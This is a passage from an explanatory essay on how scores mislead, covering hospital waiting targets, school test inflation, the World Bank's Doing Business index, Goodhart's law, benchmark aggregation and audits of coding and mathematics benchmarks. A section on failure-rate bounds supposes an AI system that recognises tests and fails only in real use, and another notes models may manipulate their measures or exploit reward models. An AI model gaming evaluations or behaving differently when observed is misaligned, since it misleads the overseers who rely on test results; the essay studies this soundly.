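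Propper and colleagues did find that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could suspend patients who were unavailable or medically unfit for treatment, which paused their recorded waiting time, or remove them from the list. The study measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would miss the target unless it treated them within three months. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1%, suspensions by about 2% and removals by about 2.5%. Some of the suspensions and removals may have been legitimate corrections to the lists. The study's death rates covered patients who received treatment, so they could not show what happened to people who left the list untreated. They would also have missed the patients who went blind waiting for follow-up appointments.

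The choice of whom to count could reverse the comparison between England and Scotland. Scotland's published figures left out patients who had deferred treatment, whom doctors considered a low priority, or who needed highly specialised care. These exclusions removed about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting in December 2002. On the published figures, a larger share of patients waited over six months in England than in Scotland. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) added back the excluded patients whose waiting times were known, and Scotland then had the larger share from March 2000. Because the official data were not comparable, the paper estimated the effect of the English regime from three sets of records. All three showed that the regime had reduced the share of patients waiting over six months, by between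 6 and 9 percentage points relative to Scotland.

Neither study can separate the effect of the targets from the effects of publicity and the threat of dismissal. However, Scotland's later experience points in the same direction. *NHS performance gap narrows across the UK*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that Scotland improved markedly on measures tied to targets and performance management, and that its waiting times broadly matched England's.

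### What patients knew at Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009 many patients suffered appalling care at Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had dropped from three stars to none in 2004, an early warning from the rating system. Yet in 2008 the trust obtained foundation status, a form of independence meant for organisations that performed well. The barrister Robert Francis led a public inquiry into how so many official bodies had missed the problem.

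According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), the regional health authority and the Department of Health had scrutinised the trust before its application, and local scrutiny committees and patient groups had noticed no systemic failings. Attention to the hospital's death rates helped to uncover the failings, but they came to light mainly because a determined group of patients and people close to them kept complaining.

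Francis blamed the trust's board above all for not listening to patients and tolerating poor standards. According to HFMA's *The Francis report*, a summary for health service finance managers, he attributed this failure partly to the board's focus on national targets for access to care. Waiting times in England could therefore improve overall while managers at one hospital neglected the patients already on its wards.

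The case is good evidence that complaints can contain information missing from a rating. It does not show how reliably complaints identify failing hospitals, because every large hospital receives some, and an inquiry into a known disaster cannot show how many similar complaints were made at hospitals without serious failures. The patients' accounts explained what was wrong on the wards, and the death rates, which were also aggregate scores, gave outsiders a reason to take those accounts seriously.

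### School tests that pupils had not practised

Teachers who know which kinds of question come up each year can raise test scores by having students practise those and neglecting the rest of the subject. Developers can train AI models for particular benchmarks in much the same way.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked for this in a large American school district where officials pressed schools to raise scores. The district had replaced its standardised test with a competing one in 1987. Average scores in third-grade mathematics dropped at once by about half a school year, then returned to roughly their earlier level over the next three years. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to a sample of third-grade classes. These pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than the district's average on the new test.

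Almost none of the recovery carried over to the old test, which covered similar material. Most of it should have carried over if pupils had become better at mathematics. Teachers and pupils had apparently become familiar with one test and then with the other. Pupils may have tried less hard on a test that did not count, but that cannot explain the original drop, which occurred on the district's official test. The evidence for reading was less consistent.

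*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the study by Koretz and colleagues was a quasi-experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The researchers had promised anonymity to get access, but this prevents others from checking the district's circumstances. Later studies in named places help answer the objection.

RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* compared Texas's results on the state test with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with little at stake for individual schools. The gains on the state test were much larger. But Texas improved faster than the country as a whole in fourth-grade mathematics on the federal test, so some of its progress was probably real.

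Chicago introduced minimum test scores for promotion from third, sixth and eighth grade. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the economist Brian Jacob found that reading and mathematics scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends in Chicago and with other large Midwestern cities, which suggests that the policy caused the rise. Among younger pupils, however, the gains did not carry over to a state exam with lower stakes.

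### Ofsted drops the single-word grade

Inspections by Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, rely more on professional judgement than standardised tests do. Inspectors visit lessons, talk to staff and pupils, and examine a school's work. Until 2024 they then reduced their findings to one overall grade, much like a star rating: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

In January 2023 Ruth Perry, the head teacher of Caversham Primary School in Reading, took her own life after Ofsted inspectors downgraded the school from outstanding to inadequate. They had rated its education and its pupils' behaviour and personal development good, but found serious weaknesses in leadership and in how the school kept children safe. Under Ofsted's rules, those weaknesses determined the overall grade. A coroner later concluded that the inspection had contributed to her death.

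The government abolished overall grades for state schools in September 2024, saying they told parents too little and put too much pressure on schools. For a year, inspectors reported only separate grades for areas such as education and leadership. In November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards, which grade each area on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional", add written explanations, and record separately whether the school meets safeguarding standards. A poor grade can still have serious consequences for a school, but parents can now see which part of its work is weak.

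There is no comparison group to show whether parents or pupils are better off under the new system. In the Caversham case, letting the worst area decide the overall rating made the safeguarding failure impossible to miss but hid the good teaching. An average could have hidden the safeguarding failure, as it could hide nightly attacks on a Vietnamese hamlet.

England moved in the opposite direction with its hospitals. On 9 September 2025 the government published new league tables that rank each trust by its average score on a set of measures, according to the British Orthopaedic Association's *Acute trust league tables* (2025). Here too, one failing can override the average, because a trust in financial deficit can do no better than the third of four performance groups. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust complains in *NHS England launches new performance framework* that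 this rule placed it 28th nationally despite high scores for access and patients' experience. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, calls the financial override "too blunt an instrument". The government may have good reason to be strict about deficits, but a patient choosing a hospital would learn little about its care from that rank.

### The end of Doing Business

From 2003 the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report assessed how easy governments made it to run a company. Researchers asked lawyers, accountants and officials about the rules for a standard imaginary firm, for example how many days it would take to register the firm or get a construction permit. The bank converted the answers into scores on ten topics, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the economies, of which there were 190 by the last editions.

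Governments wanted to rise in the ranking, and some made that an official goal. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. These goals probably encouraged some useful reforms, since a government could improve its score by abolishing a pointless form. They also gave governments a reason to change the rules the bank counted, whether or not companies noticed any difference.

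The bank also surveyed managers about their own experience. In 2015, the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared these surveys with *Doing Business* and found that its official times were a poor guide to the times firms reported. Where officials enforced rules unevenly, one company might get a permit in days while another waited months. The ranking described the law for an imaginary firm, but many readers took it as a description of business in practice.

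The index ended because of data manipulation inside the bank. In 2020 the bank paused publication after staff reported irregularities in the data, and it later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, while the bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th, its rank the year before. The bank's chief executive at the time rejected the findings about her role. Investigators also found improper changes affecting Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

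The bank discontinued *Doing Business* that month, citing these irregularities and ethical concerns about its own officials' conduct. Gaming in English hospitals had mostly involved the people being assessed, but here the organisation that calculated the score came under pressure, so auditing the countries alone would not have been enough. The bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It combines expert assessments of the rules with surveys of firms and publishes separate scores without an overall country ranking.

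## What theory says about proxies, averages and rare failures

Dishonest staff produced some of the misleading scores in hospitals and at the World Bank, but a score can also mislead when everyone who handles it is honest. Simple mathematical models show how. The causes of misleading scores need different remedies. For example, a longer test reduces the role of luck but won't stop a developer from training on the questions.

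### Picking the winner of a noisy test

Suppose a buyer tests 100 AI systems and takes the one with the highest score. Each score has two parts:

score = quality + error

Quality and error vary independently across systems, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. About one system in six therefore has a quality above 1, and the error is as likely to help a system as to hurt it.

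The top score will average about 3.55. The system that achieved it has an expected quality of about 1.77, while the best system in the field has a quality of about 2.51. The buyer gets a good system, but on average half of its score is luck, and a better one was probably available.

These numbers follow from the properties of normal distributions. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The largest of 100 draws is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.55 (2.508 × 1.414). Because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, a system's expected quality is half its score.

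| Systems tested | Average top score | Expected quality of the winner | Best quality in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Testing more systems still helps the buyer, since the winner's quality keeps rising. But the top score also overstates that quality by more as the leaderboard grows, with the gap rising from about 1.1 to 2.3.

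*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this problem to drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because you can "just use Bayes". Here, that means halving every score to estimate quality. Halving doesn't change the ranking, but a similar correction can change it when some systems took a more accurate test than others. A score of 3.0 on a test with an error variance of 1 gives an estimated quality of 1.5. A score of 2.5 on a longer test with an error variance of 0.25 gives an estimate of 2.0, so the system with the lower score is probably better.

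The correction works only if the buyer knows how large the error is. Repeating the test with new questions reveals the part of the error that comes from luck, which makes a score less reliable. But a system that is good at multiple-choice questions and poor at the work they represent will gain from that skill every time, so repeating the test doesn't reveal this advantage, which makes the score less valid.

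The bell curve also matters because it makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. It finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when errors are normally distributed. But when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the highest scores.

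A simpler example shows why. Suppose one system in a hundred has learned leaked answers, which add 10 points to its score regardless of its quality. A group of 100 systems has a 63% chance of including at least one of these. If it does, a system with leaked answers will almost certainly get the highest score, though its quality will on average be little better than the group average. The buyer would do better to discard every system that scores above 6 than to choose the one with the highest score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops the theory without also assuming that error and quality are independent.

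### The other forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this selection effect regressional Goodhart and argue that it occurs with any inexact measure. They also describe three ways that optimizing for a proxy can break its connection with the goal: extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure outside the range in which they checked it. Sometimes the relation between the measure and the goal was always more complicated than it looked. If true quality equals s − s²/100 for a score of s, then quality and score differ by at most one point for scores up to 10. A developer who has seen only such scores might expect a score of 80 to mean a quality of 80. The actual quality would be 16, lower than the 25 at a score of 50. In other cases the relation changes at some boundary. Manheim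 and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

A safety test could fail in the same way. Its scores might match the rate of real incidents for weak systems but not for much stronger ones. The Bayesian correction would not help, because it would rely only on data from the weak systems.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so changes its relation to the goal. Drilling pupils for a particular school test is one example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that stand in for human raters, gives a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so such a model may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores from the model then yields longer answers that are no better. The simplest version is changing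 the record directly, as ambulance staff apparently did with arrival times.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. The best-known example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant also model a subtler case, based on Campbell's law. Suppose a buyer's test favours long answers, and a developer wants its models to recommend a sponsor's products. The developer makes its long-winded models recommend them more often and its terse models less often. On average its models recommend the sponsor no more than before, so an inspector who samples them at random may notice nothing. But the buyer chooses from the top of the ranking, where the long-winded models are, and so gets models that recommend the sponsor often.

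A model might also manipulate a measure. The 2022 study of reward models did not cover this because its models were too weak to do it, and it includes a warning that its findings might not hold for stronger models.

### Metrics that inform and metrics that motivate

The cobra story involves a choice among imperfect metrics, which every organisation with a target has to make. Blanken and Lepore (2015), in *Performance measurement in military operations*, use a principal-agent model to analyse this choice for armies at war. In such a model, one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) to do a job, and here the agent is the military organisation that carries out the operation. The principal has to consider both what a metric encourages the agent to do and how much can be learned from it. The principal is also uncertain about what kind of agent it has and what kind of environment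 the agent is operating in. Blanken and Lepore derive the conditions under which these uncertainties lead the principal to choose a metric that induces pathological behaviour.

A simplified version of the Vietnam War can illustrate the problem. A conscientious commander will do whatever wins the war, so headquarters needs no metric to motivate him and can use the most informative one, perhaps a yearly survey of whether villagers feel safe. A careerist works only for results that headquarters rewards. The survey gives him little reason to try because its results come late and depend on much besides his efforts, whereas the body count responds to his patrols within days.

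If headquarters can't tell whether a commander is a careerist or conscientious, it may judge him by body count to be sure of getting some effort. That works if the war depends on killing enemy soldiers. If it depends on protecting villages, a careerist judged this way will do the wrong job, and a conscientious commander may too if he fears for his career.

Headquarters may then conclude that the war is going well. Suppose it gives its strategy an even chance of working, and expects a high body count in 90% of months if the strategy is working and in 30% if it is failing. A high count should raise its confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But if commanders under pressure deliver a high count in 90% of months either way, the count contains no information about the strategy, and confidence should have stayed at 50%. A headquarters that understood how its commanders responded to pressure would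 discount their reports and would not be misled on average. This false optimism therefore requires both a poor metric and a mistaken belief about the agent or the war.

England put motivation ahead of information when it set targets for hospital waiting times. Pool and colleagues put information first when they advised the army to keep hamlet scores out of performance reviews. AI benchmarks involve the same trade-off. A famous public benchmark gives developers a strong incentive to improve whatever it covers, but outsiders learn more about what the models can do from a private test that developers cannot prepare for.

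### What an average lets a system get away with

Suppose two systems take tests in three areas. One scores 90, 90 and 30, and the other scores 68 in all three. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by three, gives 70 for the uneven system and 68 for the steady one. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, reverses the ranking, with about 62 for the uneven system and 68 for the steady one.

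The two means differ in how far strength in one area can make up for failure in another. With an equally weighted arithmetic mean, a point gained in one area offsets a point lost in any other. With a geometric mean, equal percentage changes offset each other, so if the uneven system's 30 drops by one point, one of its 90s must rise by about three points to compensate.

Each calculation suits a different kind of work. If each of a customer's tasks falls into one area and the areas are equally common, the arithmetic mean gives the chance of success on a random task, and the uneven system is slightly better. If every task needs all three skills in turn, and success at each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing a task is the product of the three success rates. The uneven system completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24%, of tasks and the steady one completes 31%. The geometric mean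 always ranks systems in the same order as this product.

If the weak area has more than about 37% of the total weight, the steady system has the higher arithmetic mean too. A fitted index, such as Epoch AI's, sets its weights differently, but high scores on some benchmarks can still offset low scores on others.

A geometric mean is still a poor guarantee of safety. A system that scores 100, 100 and 32 has a geometric mean of 68.4 and beats the steady system, even if the 32 is for refusing to help with weapons. An evaluator has to set a separate minimum for each critical area to stop strengths elsewhere from making up for a failure there. The geometric mean also depends on a meaningful zero. Adding 200 to every score would be harmless on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Elo, but it changes the ranking by geometric mean. The earlier uneven system then gets 268.4 and the steady one 268,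 which puts the uneven system ahead again. The averages of letter grades for Vietnamese hamlets had a similar weakness.

### How a third system can reverse the other two

Mean ranks ignore how many points separate two systems, which seems to avoid the problem of scale, but adding a third system can reverse their order. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks, so A leads with a mean rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. A third system, C, is then added. It comes last on the three tasks where A beat B and falls between B and A on the other two. A's mean rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads.

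| | Ranks without C | Mean | Ranks with C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| C | – | – | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads A, although neither has changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. The lead changed because of C, which finished last overall.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems of this kind have no perfect solution. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and AI models as candidates. No method that combines the rankings on separate tasks into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

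- No single task dictates the overall order whatever happens on the others.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The method works for every logically possible combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and at least three models.

Mean ranks break the third condition. Majority voting between pairs satisfies it, since C cannot affect the vote between A and B, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which gives no ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such a cycle in the formal logic results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when they counted accuracy, speed and shortness of the answer as one vote each.

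| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because scores contain more information than ranks. Adding another model to the comparison does not change the average scores of the models already in it. But an average treats all points as equal, so developers have an incentive to work on the tasks where points are easiest to gain.

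### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem proves that reversals can happen, but not how common they are. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how easily the rankings change in seven real benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. For each one they calculated its diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs between tasks, and its sensitivity, meaning how far the overall ranking can shift after a change that should not matter.

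For benchmarks based on ranks, the researchers searched for the lower-ranked models whose addition would most change the order of the top fifth. For benchmarks based on scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This keeps the order of the models on each task but shrinks the differences between them, so the task has less influence on the average. They then searched for the amounts of noise that changed the overall ranking most.

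More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for benchmarks based on scores and 0.61 for those based on ranks. In the worst case, 54% of model pairs switched order in the varied OpenLLM collection, compared with 12% in SuperGLUE, a set of more similar language tasks.

This trade-off follows partly from logic. If one model beats another on every task, no choice of weights can reverse their order, so weights matter only where tasks disagree. The strength of the trade-off, however, is an empirical finding about 18 benchmarks, and the sensitivity figures describe a worst case in which one task may count a hundred times as much as another. When the simulation kept at least half of the answers in every task, the figure for OpenLLM fell from 54% to 13%. Still, the more varied the components of any broad index are, the more its ranking depends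 on the weights its makers chose.

Gordienko and colleagues object to the last condition in Arrow's theorem, that a method must handle every possible combination of rankings, because real measures follow patterns. For example, it may be possible to arrange the models along a line, as voters arrange parties from left to right, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting among an odd number of measures then always produces a consistent ranking. Across different sets of models and measures on MMLU, majority voting was consistent in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

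Majority voting ranked models more consistently when the measures were similar. It never produced a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with three measures of accuracy, and it gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. When Gordienko and colleagues instead ranked models by mean rank across accuracy, time and length, adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 of the 57 subjects. On world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of 16 models, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. When voting gives no full ranking, they recommend looking for a model that beats every other and, if there is none, publishing a shortlist.

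Resistance to rigging, like sensitivity to new entrants, is a reason to prefer one aggregation rule over another. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of the ranking, assuming that this training makes the model the best on those tasks and has no effect on the others. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. A model's mean win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, and is closely related to its mean rank.

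Suppose the leading model has an average score of 60% and a win rate of 95%, while a model in the middle has 40% and 50%. If the middle model gets perfect marks on eight of the 24 tasks, it gains 60 points on each, which raises its average by 20 points and matches the leader's. But a perfect result can raise its win rate on a task by only 50 points, so it needs 22 perfect results to close the 45-point gap. Ranking by win rate, which lets an irrelevant third model reverse the order of two others, is therefore harder to rig by training on the test than ranking by average score.

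### A thousand tests without a failure

All these methods compare systems, but a decision to release one often depends on whether serious failures are rare enough. Even a perfect test result leaves a good deal of uncertainty about how rare such failures are.

Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large numbers of tests, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound. At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 daily failures.

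The true failure rate may be far below this bound, or even zero. The tests are still informative, since a system that failed 1% of the time would almost never pass all 1,000. But an evaluator would need about 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. Small benchmarks leave much more uncertainty. Gordienko and colleagues found a pattern in all 57 subjects of MMLU, but noted that its underlying probability could still be as low as 0.937.

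The bound for a particular danger can also be much weaker than for the whole test. If only ten of the 1,000 tests concern biological weapons, ten passes leave an upper bound of 26% for such requests. Tests that resemble one another weaken the bound too. A test set might consist of 50 requests in 20 wordings each. In the extreme case, the system always treats the 20 wordings alike, so the evaluator has only 50 independent results and the bound rises to about 6%.

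Even the 0.3% bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests left out, and the system fails on half of them. Those requests alone would cause 50,000 failures a day, and no number of additional tests of the old kind would reveal the problem. Users who search for weaknesses make such gaps more likely to matter. A system in use can also change its surroundings, for instance when people adapt to its answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that tests before release can miss harmful dynamics that appear only after deployment.

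A system that behaves differently under test breaks the bound in another way. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and never fails those, but fails on 5% of the requests it does not identify as tests. Its failure rate under test is only 0.05%, and it has a 61% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. In use, if it never mistakes a real request for a test, it will fail 500,000 times a day. More tests that it recognises would not help. The evaluator would have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or examine evidence other than the system's answers.

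### What the theory leaves open

None of these results gives the size of the error for a particular benchmark. In the example of 100 systems, the buyer lost considerable quality because the error varied as much as the quality did. If the error had a variance of 0.01, the winner's expected quality would be 2.50, almost the same as the best system's 2.51. The theory covers both cases, and a table of final scores does not show which one applies.

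Blanken and Lepore identify conditions under which a choice of metric is harmful, but do not establish how often AI developers and their customers meet them. Arrow's theorem does not rule out a benchmark whose top ten models always rank in the same order. Repeating a test cannot reveal some errors, and to find those, a benchmark's makers need to compare its scores with results outside the test.

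## Audits of the tests behind the scores

Auditors can find many of a benchmark's errors by reading the test. They check the items, the answer key, the scoring code and whether the test measures the ability it claims to measure. For example, a benchmark called "geographical reasoning" might include a question about Australia's capital. The item is faulty if it asks for "the capital" without naming the country, and the answer key is faulty if it says Sydney. The scoring code is faulty if it accepts "Canberra" but rejects "Canberra, Australia". Even without these faults, the question would test memory, so a high score on such questions would not support a claim about reasoning.

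Checking a test's items and answers requires someone who can do the tasks, which is expensive when the tasks are hard. Checking whether the test measures the intended construct also requires comparing it with other tests. Its scores should correlate with scores on tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

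### Reviews of several hundred benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers had designed and justified 445 language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, then used keywords to cut these to 2,189 and a language model to cut them to 522. Finally, 29 experts decided which of those to include.

The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers concluded. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems and counts an answer only if it exactly matches the correct one.

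| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Makers defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Makers presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Makers compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Makers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Scoring relied at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested constructs, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused existing material, which can have hidden limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

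These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question with 50% agreement expected by chance, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review assessed what benchmark makers wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies published only on their own websites.

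Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) similarly reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They searched conference papers and preprints by keyword, checked the abstracts by hand, and divided the benchmarks among themselves, with a second author checking each assessment. They found no new kinds of problem after the first 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to compile a list of problems, but less suited to estimating how common each one is. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

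Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 tested only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected. A total of 143 benchmarks tested the model on a single exchange, although a user can lead a model towards a harmful answer over many turns.

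Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks mainly or only reported the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and the makers of just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. On a pass-or-fail scale, an insulting joke and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. The researchers also cite evidence that safety scores may mostly reflect a model's general capability.

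A pass rate also says little about how often users will meet a failure. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple adjustment:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those concerning violence or extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5.9% of requests were for sexual content and 0.8% concerned violence or extremism. Multiplying each share by the proportion of test requests the model didn't refuse gives about 115 unrefused requests for sexual content per 10,000 queries and 12 concerning violence or extremism. The refusal rates are close, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of almost ten. The estimate assumes that WildChat's users are typical and that real requests are as easy to recognise as the test requests.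 It also leaves out severity, and the unrefused requests concerning violence or extremism could do more harm despite being fewer.

### Coding tests that rejected correct programs

Reviews like these show how benchmark makers work, but to find out how many items in a given test are wrong, someone has to check each one. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem that developers reported and fixed in a public software project. A model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes the task if its own fix passes every hidden test. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers per task, and removed those with obvious faults.

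Many faults remained. For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company took 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. One task came with tests that looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct program that used another name failed.
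- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample of frequently failed tasks. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so such a sample will contain unusually many of them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, would be faulty. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover those 362.

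The sample was also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests that are too lenient. Wrong solutions pass such tests, so o3 might have "solved" those tasks every time, which would have kept them out of the audit.

The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, slower progress than before. Even 82 faulty tasks could explain the slowdown. If passing all 82 required inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without it would score about 84%.

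OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the audit. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected those tasks and ran their tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their count 249 were broken. The two counts are 27% and 34% of the public set, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

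This time the percentages refer to all 731 tasks, although people checked only the ones that the filter had flagged. The audit also looked for lenient tests, which let incomplete code through and so matter to developers who have to decide whether to accept it. Engineers named these as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Lenient tests may help explain the 80.3% score. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so by submitting incomplete fixes, guessing what the tests required, or remembering the original solution.

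*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This is broadly consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a successor. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center had chosen the benchmark for a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety.

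A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is. This matters for safety because OpenAI uses capability results in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding how to handle dangerous capabilities. If scores are too low, the company might apply too few safeguards.

### Errors in 42% of a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, which made the set, kept most of the problems private. Early checks by mathematicians suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

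Human reviewers then went through the set, and the corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of the original 350, which together make up the 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest group, the review changed or removed 19 of 50 problems.

GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected version, according to Digital Applied. If the model had failed all 19 faulty problems on the old test and then solved all 12 that Epoch AI corrected, its score would have risen to about 69%. The corrections could therefore account for nearly all of the increase, but only in this extreme case. The two scores also come from separate reports, which may have used different settings.

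The old answer key would also have hidden later progress. A mathematician who got every Tier 4 problem right might have scored only 62% under that key. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98% on Tier 4.

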